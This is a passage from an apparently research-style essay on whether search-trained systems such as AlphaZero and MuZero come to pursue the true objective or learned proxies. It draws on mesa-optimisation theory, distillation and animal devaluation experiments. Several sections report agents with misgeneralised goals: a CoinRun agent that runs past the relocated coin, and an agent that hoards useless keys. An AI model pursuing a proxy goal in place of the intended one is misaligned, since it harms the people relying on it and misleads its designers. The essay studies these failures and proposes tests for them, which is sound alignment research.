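Hubinger and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, reached a similar conclusion about systems that pair a hand-written search with a learned model of the objective. They do see an advantage in this arrangement. In an environment where pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and only the lamp earns reward, an agent that maximises button presses behaves exactly like one that maximises light, so training on behaviour alone can't distinguish them. A model trained to predict reward would be penalised for expecting it at the moment of the press, even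 if that false prediction produced good behaviour. Even so, they warn that data from the training environment don't determine what the model will predict elsewhere.

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, corrected the way Byrnes had first put his point. Byrnes had written that the value function would differ from the reward function, if only because the two take different inputs. Demski replied that nobody should want them to be equal. Reward scores the present moment and value predicts the total still to come, so the two ought to disagree. What one wants is a value function that solves the Bellman equation for the given reward and a model of the world. In a simple deterministic case, the equation is

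V(s) = r(s) + γ max V(s′)

where the maximum is over the states s′ that the agent can reach in one step. Demski's illustration was an agent that earns reward for being high up and is standing at the top of a slide. To put numbers on it, let the reward at each step be the agent's height, with γ at 0.9. The top of the slide has a height of 3, and from there the agent can only slide to the bottom, where it stays at height 0. A nearby ledge has a height of 1, and the agent can stay there indefinitely. The top has a value of 3 and the ledge has a value of 10, since 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. An agent whose value function copied the reward function would choose the slide. Byrnes accepted the correction and agreed to compare the value function with the expected sum of rewards.

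In Hex there are no rewards before the end, so the equation sets a position's value to that of the best position the player can move to, with the sign reversed because the opponent moves next. The rules determine the scores of finished games. The solution is +1 wherever the player to move can force a win and −1 everywhere else. A partial check on a value network is therefore to compare its estimate for a position with the estimate it gives after looking one move ahead. If the two differ, the equation fails at that position. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a network trained under the ordinary rule could be wrong about who is winning once the rule is reversed, yet give consistent estimates until the last move, where they would conflict with the new scores.

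Demski also thinks average accuracy is the wrong standard. He would ask for a value function with zero or very low probability of being catastrophically wrong. Search makes this more pressing because it favors positions with high estimates, including those the network badly overrates. When the network badly underrates a position, the search only misses an opportunity.

Byrnes drew a distinction that resolves part of the disagreement. An agent may use a learned evaluator to grade its plans. Separately, its model of the world may include the evaluator, which lets it plan to get high grades by any means. Turner told Byrnes that his own warnings against building agents around plan evaluation were about agents that aim at the grade itself. AlphaZero grades its plans, but it models only the board, and nothing on a Go board corresponds to its evaluator, so it can't plan to manipulate its own score.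 The remaining disagreement between Turner and Gwern is over the factual question of whether the system's choices follow the true score or a proxy when the two differ.

### The policy without its search

The distilled policy has no search tree to deepen, so Gwern's main argument does not apply to it. In his terms, only the cache remains, without a function that could recompute a wrong entry.

Shard theorists expect a distilled policy to consist of many influences on its decisions, each active in particular contexts. Their theory grew out of model-free training, where reward strengthens these influences. In November 2022 Turner withdrew his claim that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, saying it is not generally true, even for policy gradients. His essay now claims only that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. Training on visit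 counts has the same effect in expert iteration, so the weaker claim applies there too.

The theory allows for agents that pursue outcomes. Some who favour it expect capable agents to care about outcomes, because an influence on an agent's choices steers more effectively towards whatever reinforced it if it responds to what those choices would lead to. For instance, a Hex network's tendency to close gaps might depend on whether closing a particular gap would complete a chain. Such pursuit would still be local, since the tendency is inactive unless a chain is nearly finished.

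Readers have fairly asked what this theory predicts beyond the ordinary behaviour of a neural network, since AlphaZero's value network also gives different estimates in different contexts. To add something, the theory would have to predict that the influences on a network's moves can be changed separately, for example that one could suppress its tendency to block without disturbing its tendency to close gaps. This should be harder in a network that chose every move by one internal estimate of the chance of winning.

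A related argument is about where preferences are stored. In many reinforcement learning systems, an actor chooses or proposes actions and a critic estimates how good things are. A person who has never taken heroin may plan never to touch it, even though it would strongly excite their reward system. One side argues that extracting only the reward circuitry would therefore get the person's values wrong, because the aversion comes from their history and is stored in the actor. The other side replies that people who think ahead imagine addiction and its consequences, and the critic rates that prospect as terrible. On this view, the critic still determines deliberate choices, apart from errors of generalisation.

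In AlphaZero, the policy network is the actor and the value network is the critic. The policy's preferences can affect the full system even when the value network would rate the moves differently, because they decide which moves the search evaluates. Under the conventions of the Hex example, suppose the leading move has a prior of 0.8, a search value of +0.3 and nearly all of 800 visits. Its score is then about 0.33, while an unvisited move scores about 28 (the square root of 800) times its prior, so the search never visits a move with a prior below about 1.2 percent. If the leading move is worth +0.6, the threshold rises to about 2.2 percent, so the search explores fewer unlikely moves when it already has a good one. The system may therefore pass over a move that its value network would have rated best. During training, added noise sometimes brings such moves into the search. Without that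 noise, the omission reflects only the actor's preference, and the distilled policy has the same preference.

### Whether built-in search leaves less for the network to do

A network might instead learn to plan internally. Hubinger and colleagues call a learned algorithm that itself carries out optimisation a mesa-optimiser, and they ask when training will produce one. They assume that training has a total amount of optimisation P to spend and that the environment contains N kinds of situation, each needing a different policy. Training can spend its effort on tuned responses, which it must spread over all N, or on an internal search that works everywhere. If the internal search contributes x in each situation and costs f(x) to build, each situation gets

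(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose that f(x) is 100x. With ten kinds of situation, each unit of internal search means giving up ten units of tuning in every situation, so training should build no internal search. With a thousand kinds, it means giving up only a tenth of a unit, so training should build as much as it can. Hubinger and colleagues give chess and Go as examples of tasks diverse enough that tuned responses do not scale, and they think that a model-free network able to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search.

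They suggest that a hard-coded search such as MCTS might reduce the benefit of mesa-optimisers, because the learned part needs to do less optimisation itself. If so, policies trained by expert iteration would be less likely to plan internally than those from model-free training.

The formula does not by itself imply that built-in search weakens the incentive to learn search. If built-in search contributes a fixed amount h in every situation, it adds h to the total whatever x is, so the best x is unchanged. The suggestion needs diminishing returns, where the system already searches enough that more would gain little. That is plausible for the full system but less so for the policy network, because its loss compares the network's immediate output with the result of the finished search. However good the search is, anything it found that the network missed still adds to the loss, and the search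 results improve as the network does. Researchers have found look-ahead inside the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, so built-in search does not remove the incentive altogether. Finding out whether it weakens the incentive would require a comparison with networks trained without built-in search.

Speed may matter more, because the search calls the network hundreds of times for each move, which gives designers a reason to keep the network fast. *Risks from Learned Optimization* argues that a penalty on computing time favours heuristics worked out in advance over internal search. But if an internal planner does develop, the same penalty favours one that aims at proxies that proved useful in training, because working out how everything bears on the real objective at each decision takes longer. In the paper's example, a child who cares only about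 spreading its genes must reason that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, which is much slower than caring about pain directly. On this reasoning, a distilled policy that looks a few moves ahead within one pass through its layers is more likely to judge the positions it reaches by a won piece or an exposed king than by the result of the game.

### Distillation as a way to pass on an aim

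Paul Christiano drew a more hopeful lesson from the same training loop. His *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, first posted in October 2017, treats the program as a model for building powerful systems that keep the aims of weaker ones. A procedure he calls amplification uses a weak policy many times to reach better decisions than the policy could in one step. Distillation then trains the policy to make those decisions directly, and the cycle repeats. In AlphaGo Zero, tree search is the amplification. Outside games, it might mean breaking a question into parts and having the policy answer each one.

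The approach appeals to Christiano because nobody has to write down a reward function that captures everything people care about. The process moves towards a fixed point, which is a policy that the improvement step leaves unchanged. If each step makes the policy more capable and preserves its alignment with people's intentions, many steps will as well. He says that tree search aimed at a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment, but letting a well-intentioned policy think for longer might.

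In AlphaGo Zero, the search target for a move is λπ(a)/(α − q(a)). For any move the policy still plays, this equals π(a) only if α − q(a) equals λ, so at a fixed point all such moves have the same search value. This doesn't guarantee that the value is correct, or that a move whose probability has fallen to zero was worse. The fixed point depends on the values, which are tied to the results of real games. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of Christiano's proposal, similarly observed that AlphaGo's amplification stays on course because the search is ultimately tied to a formal score. A network that tried to improve its Go moves only by running its own evaluations for longer would have no outside standard for judging whether it was getting better.

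Christiano's scheme also assumes that distillation preserves alignment. A reader of the post objected that an arbitrary supervised learning step is not safe, and called making it safe the hardest challenge of the approach. Possible remedies raised in the discussion were adversarial training, verification and transparency. Yudkowsky asked how quickly the alignment guarantee weakens as the imitation becomes less exact. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation is implausible and said he would rely on other safeguards, including a smarter overseer with insight into the weaker agent's reasoning.

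AlphaGo Zero's network does not imitate the search exactly, since it plays about 2,000 Elo points worse without the search. This doesn't necessarily mean that its aim has changed, because a weaker policy may pursue the same result and make more mistakes. But a policy could also match the search almost everywhere and depart from it in the few positions where winning conflicts with a proxy. If one training position in 10,000 is like this, and the policy's loss there is 5 units above the minimum, the average loss rises by only 0.0005. The difference would barely affect training, even if those positions became common later.

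### Predictions that evidence could separate

The positions differ in what they predict for experiments that someone could run.

| Experiment | One prediction | A contrary prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Give a trained full system more simulations in positions where winning conflicts with a proxy | Gwern: its choices move towards winning as the search deepens | Turner and Byrnes: they move only where the search reaches real results or better estimates, and otherwise keep following the proxy |
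| Pair an old policy network with a value network trained on a different reward | Byrnes: choices follow the new value network | If some preferences sit in the actor: the system goes on neglecting moves to which the old policy gives little probability |
| Change the worth of an outcome and signal the change to a distilled policy | If the policy has acquired the planner's aim: its choices change wherever it can foresee the outcome | Shard theory: they change in some familiar contexts and stay the same in others |
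| Compare the distilled policy with the search in positions unlike those in training | If distillation preserves the aim: disagreements look like scattered mistakes and shrink as the network gets stronger | If it does not: disagreements lean consistently towards a proxy and persist in strong networks |
| Train identical networks with search targets and with model-free training, then measure look-ahead inside them | Hubinger and colleagues: the search-trained network has less | If search targets reward look-ahead more directly: it has as much or more, or develops it sooner |

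The comparison of training methods needs networks of equal playing strength, because a stronger network may look further ahead however it was trained. The test that signals a change in what outcomes are worth needs a policy that has already learned what the signal means. Otherwise, the result will be as ambiguous as in the reversed Hex example.

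## Tests that separate pursuing an outcome from repeating what worked

Animal psychologists have long tested whether an animal's behaviour changes when they change the value of its outcome. A rat may press a lever because it expects food and wants it, or because pressing has produced food in that cage before. Both explanations predict the same behaviour during training, as they do for a network that has learned to reproduce a planner's moves.

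### Making a reward worthless

*Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making* (Gershman, Markman and Otto, 2014) describes the classic version of the test, which Adams published in 1982. Rats learned to press a lever for sucrose. Adams then paired the sucrose with illness, separately from the lever. When the rats next had access to the lever, they stopped pressing it, even though pressing it had never made them ill. The lever delivered no sucrose during this test, because otherwise the rats could have learned from the sucrose itself that pressing was no longer worthwhile, which requires no foresight.

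The result counts against Edward Thorndike's law of effect, according to which animals repeat actions that have brought reward. Illness had never followed a press, so the law predicts no change in pressing. The result fits Edward Tolman's view that animals use an internal map of what leads to what. Drummond and Niv (2024) note that Tolman's account also predicts that an animal should stop if the action no longer produces the outcome.

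But Dickinson reported in 1985 that rats given much more training kept pressing after the sucrose had lost its value. Psychologists call behaviour goal-directed if it responds to outcome devaluation and habitual if it does not. Goal-directed behaviour in this sense pursues an outcome.

### Planning and habit as two controllers

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, explained these results by proposing that the brain might run two reinforcement learning methods side by side. One is tree search through a learned model of the task. The other is caching, which stores only each action's expected long-run reward as a single number, with no record of what the reward was.

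Suppose pressing the lever drops a pellet into a food tray, and the rat then enters the tray to eat. If the pellet is worth 1, both methods assign pressing a value of 1. After the pellet is devalued to 0, tree search works through the steps again and assigns pressing a value of 0. The cached value stays at 1 until the rat has pressed the lever and received the spoiled food.

The two methods make different errors. Tree search makes better use of limited experience, because a new fact immediately affects the value of every action that leads to it. But it takes a lot of computation, and Daw and colleagues assume that each step of search adds some computational error. Caching avoids that error but learns slowly, because a reward changes the values of earlier actions only gradually. In their model, the method with the less uncertain estimates controls the choice, so tree search controls the lever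 press early on and caching takes over after long training.

The model also predicts exceptions. If a rat can perform two actions for two different foods, it gets less experience with each, so the cached values stay uncertain and even long-practised actions should respond to devaluation. Entering the tray should also stay sensitive to devaluation, because it is one step from the food and needs little search. Rats' behaviour fits both predictions, though the evidence on tray entries is weaker. In the experiment that Daw and colleagues reproduce, the difference in tray entries was significant only after pooling the control animals with two groups that had brain lesions.

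Other lesion studies suggest that the two processes depend on different parts of the brain. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum remain sensitive to devaluation even after long training, while rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex are insensitive to it even after only moderate training. The same lever press can therefore come from either process, and an observer can't tell which by watching the rat during training.

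Daw and colleagues also mention a mixed method, common in reinforcement learning, that searches partway along a sequence of actions and uses cached values for the rest. Animals may do something similar. They can learn a new response to obtain a signal that used to accompany food, even after the food has lost its value. A planner would behave this way if it looked ahead as far as the signal and then relied on the signal's stored value. AlphaZero's search similarly relies on a learned value whenever a line of play stops at a position that the value network rates highly.

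### Planning that trains a habit

In distillation, the planner trains the habit instead of competing with it. DYNA, which Richard Sutton proposed in 1990, works the same way. The program uses stored values to choose every action. Between decisions, it revisits remembered situations, simulates results with a learned model, and trains the stored values on those results. Gershman and colleagues tested whether people do something similar.

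The participants, students at the University of Texas, chose between two images, A and B, on a first screen. They began by learning that A led to one second screen and B to another. They then made choices on the first screen only, where A paid 2 cents and B paid 1 cent, and nearly all came to prefer A. Next they made choices on the second screens only, where the screen behind A paid 1 or 2 cents and the screen behind B paid 10 or 25. Finally they made ten more choices on the first screen, without seeing what they earned or going on to a second screen.

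Neither caching nor planning alone predicts a change of preference. Participants had never chosen B and then received 25 cents, so caching leaves B's value at 1 cent. A correct planner would count only the first screen in the last phase and choose A for 2 cents. DYNA does predict a change, because replay adds the later rewards to B's stored value, which stays high after the second screen is gone.

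In the first three experiments, some participants had to count high-pitched tones while they learned about the second screens, which occupied their working memory.

| Experiment | Condition while learning about the second screens | Chose B before | Chose B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 trials, no counting | 12% | 56% |
| 1 | 30 trials, counting tones | 11% | 41% |
| 2 | 30 trials, no counting | 12% | 53% |
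| 2 | 30 trials, counting tones | 13% | 33% |
| 2 | 50 trials, no counting | 11% | 45% |
| 2 | 50 trials, counting tones | 10% | 54% |
| 3 | 30 trials, counting tones, then no rest | 12% | 40% |
| 3 | 30 trials, counting tones, then three minutes' rest | 11% | 54% |

Counting tones reduced the shift towards B, and either extra trials or a short rest restored it. This suggests an updating process that takes time and finishes before the final choices. In a fourth pair of experiments, participants counted tones during the final choices instead, and Gershman and colleagues detected no effect. The data favoured no difference by factors of about 4 and 5, which is moderate evidence.

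Participants might also have chosen B because they wrongly planned two steps ahead in the last phase, a calculation that might be short enough to do while counting tones. Clearer instructions about the last phase did not change the comparison, which makes this misunderstanding less likely. But Gershman and colleagues say other versions of the two-controller account could probably reproduce their results.

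If the DYNA explanation is right, planning gave people a preference that a correct planner would not have in the new situation. Choosing B was sensible in the two-step problem, but the preference carried over to a one-step problem in which B's reward was half of A's. A distilled policy could go wrong in the same way, by keeping the search's conclusions in situations where the search would have reached different ones.

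In *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning*, Momennejad, Otto and colleagues (2018) looked for replay in brain scans of 24 people. Participants played a thief who chose between two rooms of a building and then between two places to look for money. In some rounds, the second-stage payments changed while participants were practising that stage alone, so the best first choice changed too. Participants switched their first choice in these rounds, but not in control rounds where average payments stayed the same.

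The practice included three 30-second rests. One stage always used faces and the other scenes, so a classifier trained on brain activity could detect whether the first-stage category became active during a rest. People with more of this activity switched more often (a rank correlation of 0.54, compared with −0.13 in control rounds). The activity was strongest in the first rest, just after the payments changed, and declined as the new payments became familiar. This pattern resembles prioritised sweeping, an algorithm that replays the situations that lead to a surprising result.

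The evidence is a correlation across 24 people, so it doesn't show that replay caused the switch. The classifier also recognised only the image's category, so it could not show what participants were working out about the image.

Planning can also influence a habit by determining which action gets the credit. *Retrospective model-based inference guides model-free credit assignment* (Moran, Keramati and colleagues, 2019) reports this effect in 40 participants. They played a game set in a castle with four rooms, which sometimes contained treasure. Each of four objects opened two rooms, and each room could be opened with either of two objects.

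To detect cached preferences, Moran and colleagues offered a choice between two objects that shared a room. A planner values each object by adding up the values of its rooms, so treasure in the shared room raises both objects' values equally and should not affect the choice between them. Yet participants were more likely to repeat their last choice if the shared room had just held treasure, so some of the credit had gone to the chosen object itself.

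On every third trial, participants chose a pair of objects and an invisible ghost used one of them. Both objects could open the first room, but only the ghost's object could open the second, so participants could then work out which object it had used. Treasure in the second room raised later choices of the ghost's object by 16 percentage points and of the other object by 9. Treasure in the first room also mainly raised later choices of the ghost's object, although participants could not identify that object when the first room opened.

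Participants' knowledge of the castle guided which cached preference grew stronger. This guidance was imperfect, because the preference for the other object also grew after treasure was found in a room that object could not open. In expert iteration, search similarly determines which moves training strengthens. In both cases, the cached preference becomes more accurate without containing the reasons for it.

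Tests based only on choices can also miss some of this learning. *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values* reports that people updated stored values in ways that appeared when they rated the options but not when they chose between them. Similarly, tests of a program can avoid missing such changes by examining the value network's estimates and the policy network's probabilities as well as the moves.

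### The same test applied to AlphaZero and MuZero

Chess allows a more selective test than the reversed game of Hex, because it has three results and the value of one can be lowered without changing the others. In Armageddon chess, a draw counts as a win for Black. Suppose AlphaZero was trained with draws worth 0 and now plays White under Armageddon scoring, where a draw is worth −1 to it. Freezing the network's weights during the test prevents new learning, as withholding the sucrose did for the rats.

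Consider two moves with these invented chances:

| Move | Win | Draw | Loss | Value under ordinary scoring | Value under Armageddon scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 90% | 0% | +0.10 | −0.80 |
| B | 45% | 5% | 50% | −0.05 | −0.10 |

The value network still rates A higher, and no formula applied to its output can correct this, because an old estimate of 0 might mean either a certain draw, now worth −1, or equal chances of winning and losing, still worth 0. If the network instead gave separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, the search could apply the new scores to them immediately. How well a system adapts therefore depends partly on whether its stored values keep the outcomes separate.

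AlphaZero's search can adapt if the simulator uses the new scores and some simulated lines reach the end of the game. Suppose, as before, that a share f of simulations reach a finished game, and that those games have the win, draw and loss rates in the table. The search value of A is 0.10 − 0.90f, and the value of B is −0.05 − 0.05f, so B becomes the better move once f exceeds about 18 percent. In a simplified endgame, the full system would probably switch to B, provided that the old policy gave B enough probability for the search to try it. In the opening, almost no line finishes, so the system would keep steering towards drawish positions.

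As in Hex, the policy network's input would not show the change, so the network would keep recommending A. The rats in the devaluation experiment, by contrast, had experienced the illness.

MuZero's search would not adapt at any stage of a chess game, just as in Hex. In an Atari game, it would also rely on its learned reward predictor. If the designers cut the value of a piece of fruit from 100 points to 0, the predictor would still predict 100 until the agent had collected some fruit and trained on the new score. If an engineer replaced the predictor with a corrected one, the search would stop making short detours for fruit, but the value network's estimates would still include points for fruit beyond the end of each line.

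Tolman's second prediction, about actions that stop producing their outcome, provides another test. The designers could change what a move does while keeping the value of each outcome the same.

| Component | If an outcome's worth changes | If a move's effect changes |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's search near the end of the game | Adapts at once, given the new scores | Adapts at once, given the new rules |
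| AlphaZero's search early in the game | Hardly adapts, because most lines end in old estimates | Follows the new rules, but judges the resulting positions by old estimates |
| MuZero's search | Adapts after retraining | Adapts after retraining |
| MuZero's reward predictor, in Atari games | Adapts after training on new scores, or if someone replaces it | Adapts after training on new experience, where the change affects rewards |
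| Value network | Adapts after retraining | Adapts after retraining |
| Policy network | Adapts after retraining on new search targets | Adapts after retraining on new search targets |

Once training resumed, the policy would change first in late positions, where searches would immediately give new policy targets. Searches from earlier positions would change only as new results corrected the value network, so the policy for the opening would probably be among the last to change.

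MuZero Reanalyze searches old positions again, which is similar to DYNA's replay, and could pass a revised value on to earlier decisions without new play. However, its value targets include rewards recorded under the old scoring, so someone would have to correct those records first. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* explains that enough replay in such methods can have the same effect as planning after a change in reward, but that replay fails if there is too little time for it or if the situation is truly new. A distilled policy running with fixed weights has no replay.

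A fair test of a distilled policy would give it the value of a draw as an input, then use a value it had not trained on. Training could use −1, 0 and +0.5, and the test could use −0.5. A policy that weighs outcomes should change its move mainly in positions where the candidate moves differ in their chance of a draw, whereas a policy that learned a separate habit for each scoring rule would have no habit for the new value. The test might not distinguish the two clearly, because a network can blend the habits it learned for nearby values. The overtraining result in rats is a reason to repeat the test at several points in training, even though a distilled policy has no second controller that could take over.

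### When the reward moves

Machine-learning researchers have mostly run a related test, which keeps the reward's value the same but moves the reward away from whatever accompanied it in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) provides the best-known examples. All its video-game agents learned with PPO, a model-free method, so the results cannot show whether training on search targets makes goal misgeneralization more or less common.

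One of the games was CoinRun, in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues then placed it at random. The agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

This is goal misgeneralisation, a term Langosco and colleagues took from Shah and colleagues (2022), who documented further cases. Langosco and colleagues define it as low reward and behaviour that fits a model of a goal-seeking agent better than a model of a mechanical device without a goal. In a small grid world, they calculated the probability that a path came from a goal-seeking agent. A path leading reliably to the goal's old location had a probability of 0.9999, while one that followed a memorised route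 and then got stuck had a probability of 0.07.

The failure occurred even though the training levels varied, because the coin was in the same place in every level. Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels greatly improved the result. Agents trained without such levels still missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that could not see it would have, so they had not ignored it completely.

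The agents also contained a critic, the counterpart of AlphaZero's value network. Langosco and colleagues compared its estimates for 950 images, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, so an agent acting on them should have stopped there or come back. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it ran through and kept going.

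The policy had therefore learned to move right, while its own critic had learned to value being at the wall. This makes it less clear that the policy was pursuing an outcome at all. Avoiding enemies on the way takes skill, but a policy could do that while simply following a habit of moving right. The grid-world definition cannot settle this, because it classifies paths by how well a goal explains them and does not test whether the agent would respond if the goal lost its value.

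In another game, keys and chests, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so the number of keys the agent found limited its score. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent sought keys for their own sake. It went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half were useless, and it sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory display.

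What an agent learns can also depend on which features its network picks up most easily. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time. Following either colour or shape would have earned the reward in training, so the reward could not have determined which one the agent would follow.

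### A MuZero agent in CoinRun

Suppose MuZero were trained on the original CoinRun levels and its value network learned to predict reward at the right-hand end. If the coin were then moved, MuZero's behavior would depend on what its reward predictor had learned.

If the predictor correctly outputs 10 points for touching the coin, the agent should collect coins that its search can reach. With MuZero's discount of 0.997 per step, a coin five steps away is worth 9.85. If the end of the level is 60 steps away, the value network assigns about 8.35 to running there, so the search selects the coin.

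If the coin is on a side ledge 30 steps away and the search looks 10 steps ahead, no line in the tree reaches the coin, even though taking it would be worth 9.14. Every line ends in an estimate from the value network, which is higher further to the right, so the agent runs past. As the agent moved, a coin would come within range of the search only if it were near the usual route. An experimenter could look for this pattern by varying the coin's distance from the route and the depth of the search. The search could also miss the coin if the policy network gave a jump towards the ledge so little probability that the search never tried it.

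The reward predictor may instead have learned to predict reward at the wall. Training would not have penalised this, since the coin and the wall were always together. MuZero's hidden state might even leave out a coin that appeared elsewhere. In that case, a deeper search would find better routes to the wall, and the agent would miss the coin more reliably.

A more accurate world model can therefore make an agent with the wrong goal do more damage. Suppose a crude model of jumps and enemies gets the agent to the right-hand end in 70 levels out of 100, and a better model gets it there in 95. If the designers have put a trap at that end, the agent with the better model hits it in 25 more levels. Langosco and colleagues make a similar point about capability in general: a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its skill to reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incompetent agent risks accidents.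 This applies to the part of the model that predicts what actions lead to. Improving the part that predicts reward would have the opposite effect, because the search would then favor actions that lead to the coin.

The permeable wall would be a useful test of how the full system differs from the distilled policy. A full MuZero system whose values peak at the wall should stop there or turn back, because the search compares positions on both sides. Its distilled policy might keep running through the wall. In training, moving right was the best choice until the episode ended, so always moving right would have matched most of the search targets. The full system would then seem to pursue a place and the distilled policy a direction, even though both came from the same training run.

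### Training that exposes the proxy

The 2 percent result suggests that it could help to include training situations where pursuing the proxy and pursuing the goal require different actions. But designers may not know what the proxy is, so *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies training in which an adversary looks for such situations.

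They first proved that ordinary training can fail. Suppose the best possible return is 1, and only 1 percent of training levels distinguish the goal from the proxy. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 0.01 on average. If training stops within 0.01 of the best return, it may stop at this policy. In deployment, where nearly every level might distinguish the two, the same policy could lose most of the available reward. The theorem shows that this is possible, but not how often it happens.

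The alternative is to minimise regret, the difference between the best return possible in a level and the return the policy gets. An adversary chooses the levels where regret is greatest. If a mouse always runs to the corner of a maze where the cheese usually is, the adversary puts the cheese somewhere else until the mouse learns to follow it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that, if a policy can observe which level it is in and its worst-case regret is within 0.01 of the lowest possible, its return is within 0.01 of the best possible on any mixture of the available levels.

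In their grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than training on randomly drawn levels. They still produced some goal misgeneralisation, because they did not always find the policy that the theorem describes. The approach also needs a reward signal that is correct in the revealing levels and a way to create those levels.

In AlphaZero's self-play, the opponent already acts partly as an adversary, because it gains by steering towards positions where following a proxy leads to defeat. But both players use the same network. If that network overrates an exposed attacking position, the opponent will try to avoid allowing it, so the games that would correct the error may seldom occur. A regret-based adversary would gain from creating those positions, but it would need an estimate of the best possible result that did not depend on the same mistaken value network.

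## Experiments that remove or replace search in training

Training one agent with search and another without it directly tests what search contributes to a policy. Several groups have done this, but they measured scores, win rates and prediction errors, not what the agents were pursuing. A CoinRun agent that always runs right gets full marks as long as the coin stays at the right-hand end, whether or not it is pursuing the coin. The experiments can still show how search influences a network during training and where the network's outputs are reliable. Both affect how much of a planner's aim the network could acquire.

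### Search targets against a policy gradient in Hex

Anthony and colleagues compared expert iteration with REINFORCE on a 9×9 Hex board, using the version of REINFORCE that DeepMind developed for the original AlphaGo. Every run started from the same network, already trained to imitate plain MCTS. None of the agents had a value network, so the architectures were identical. In one version of expert iteration, the network trained in three rounds, each on a new set of 243,000 moves from the search. Two other versions added moves in much smaller batches and kept the older moves, so that the network and the search could improve more often.

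Over five runs, expert iteration produced stronger policies than REINFORCE for the same number of network evaluations. Its policies improved in every round and varied little between runs. The versions with small batches did best. Anthony and colleagues suggest that search kept the policy from fitting its plans too closely to its current opponent, because tree search considers several replies to each move it recommends.

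This is close to a controlled comparison of the two kinds of training, but both networks started with whatever preferences they had learned in the first round of imitation, so it doesn't show what REINFORCE would have produced from a random start. The measure of effort also favours expert iteration, because it counts only network evaluations and leaves out the random games that the search played to the end. Evaluating the network halved the speed of the search, so roughly half of the search's work goes uncounted.

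The same design could test the networks' goals. An experimenter would stop both kinds of training when the networks reached equal strength, then compare their moves in positions where a familiar proxy, such as a nearly complete chain, conflicts with winning.

### Search for targets and search for experience

MuZero uses search to produce the policy targets, to choose the agent's moves during training, which determines the situations it experiences, and to choose its moves after training. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) studied these uses separately in eight environments. These were three control tasks with simulated bodies (Acrobot, Cheetah and Humanoid), three video games (Hero, Ms. Pac-Man and the simplified maze game Minipacman), 9×9 Go, and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

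Hamrick and colleagues' simplest variant looked only one action ahead when it computed targets, and it took its moves straight from the policy network. They describe it as nearly model-free, since a network that predicts the value of each action could do the same job. On a scale where an untrained network scores 0 and full MuZero scores 100, its median score across environments was 46.7. The other variants added search to one or both of these parts of training. All the scores below come from networks tested without search.

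| Environment | Search chooses training moves only | Search supplies targets only | Search does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 109.4 | 91.9 | 100.3 |
| Minipacman | 104.9 | 67.6 | 96.8 |
| Cheetah | 75.7 | 88.8 | 94.8 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 57.7 | 46.0 | 92.5 |
| Sokoban | 0.0 | 69.4 | 88.1 |
| Humanoid | 86.2 | 77.3 | 87.7 |
| 9×9 Go | 34.5 | 48.8 | 55.5 |
| Acrobot | 27.7 | −0.1 | 32.6 |
| Median | 66.7 | 68.5 | 90.3 |

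The last column describes distilled policies, which used search throughout training but not afterwards. They came close to the full system in most environments, but fell well short in Acrobot and Go. In Go, the distilled policy won 40 percent of its games against Pachi, a strong amateur-level program, while the full system won 72 percent.

The two uses of search in training, choosing moves and providing learning targets, helped in different games. In Sokoban, where one bad push can make a puzzle unsolvable, search-chosen moves were useless without search targets. In Hero and Minipacman, search-chosen moves with one-step targets did better than full MuZero. Hamrick and colleagues detected no interaction between the two uses, so their benefits seem to be roughly additive.

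A difference in goals between a search-trained agent and a model-free one could therefore come from imitating the search or from the different experience that search produces. Suppose a few CoinRun training levels have the coin on a side ledge. When the search finds the coin, the policy is trained towards moves that lead to it. The agent also reaches the coin more often, and a model-free learner given the same experience might come to value the coin too. A comparison of goals would need variants like these to separate the two effects.

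### How far ahead the imitated search looks

Hamrick and colleagues also limited the depth of the tree during training to one, two, three or five moves, and compared the resulting distilled policies with those from unlimited trees. Depth made little difference in most environments. Deeper trees did better in Sokoban and Go, but even there trees two moves deep gave reasonable results. The rank correlation between depth and score was 0.59 in Sokoban and 0.96 in Go. In Minipacman it was −0.88, so deeper trees made the policy worse. The number of simulations mattered in every environment, but in many environments too many simulations lowered the score.

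In a tree two moves deep, the value of a line is at most two predicted rewards plus the value network's estimate. Where such trees are enough, the policy mostly learns which nearby positions the value network rates highly. If the value network has learned a proxy for the true score, that proxy passes almost directly into the search targets, because no line is long enough to expose it. This fits Turner's and Byrnes's descriptions of a planner that pursues learned value better than Gwern's account of a search that recovers the true score. But Hamrick and colleagues caution that popular test environments may require little sophisticated reasoning. Depth also mattered most in Go, the test environment closest to AlphaZero's own games.

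### Unseen levels and unseen tasks

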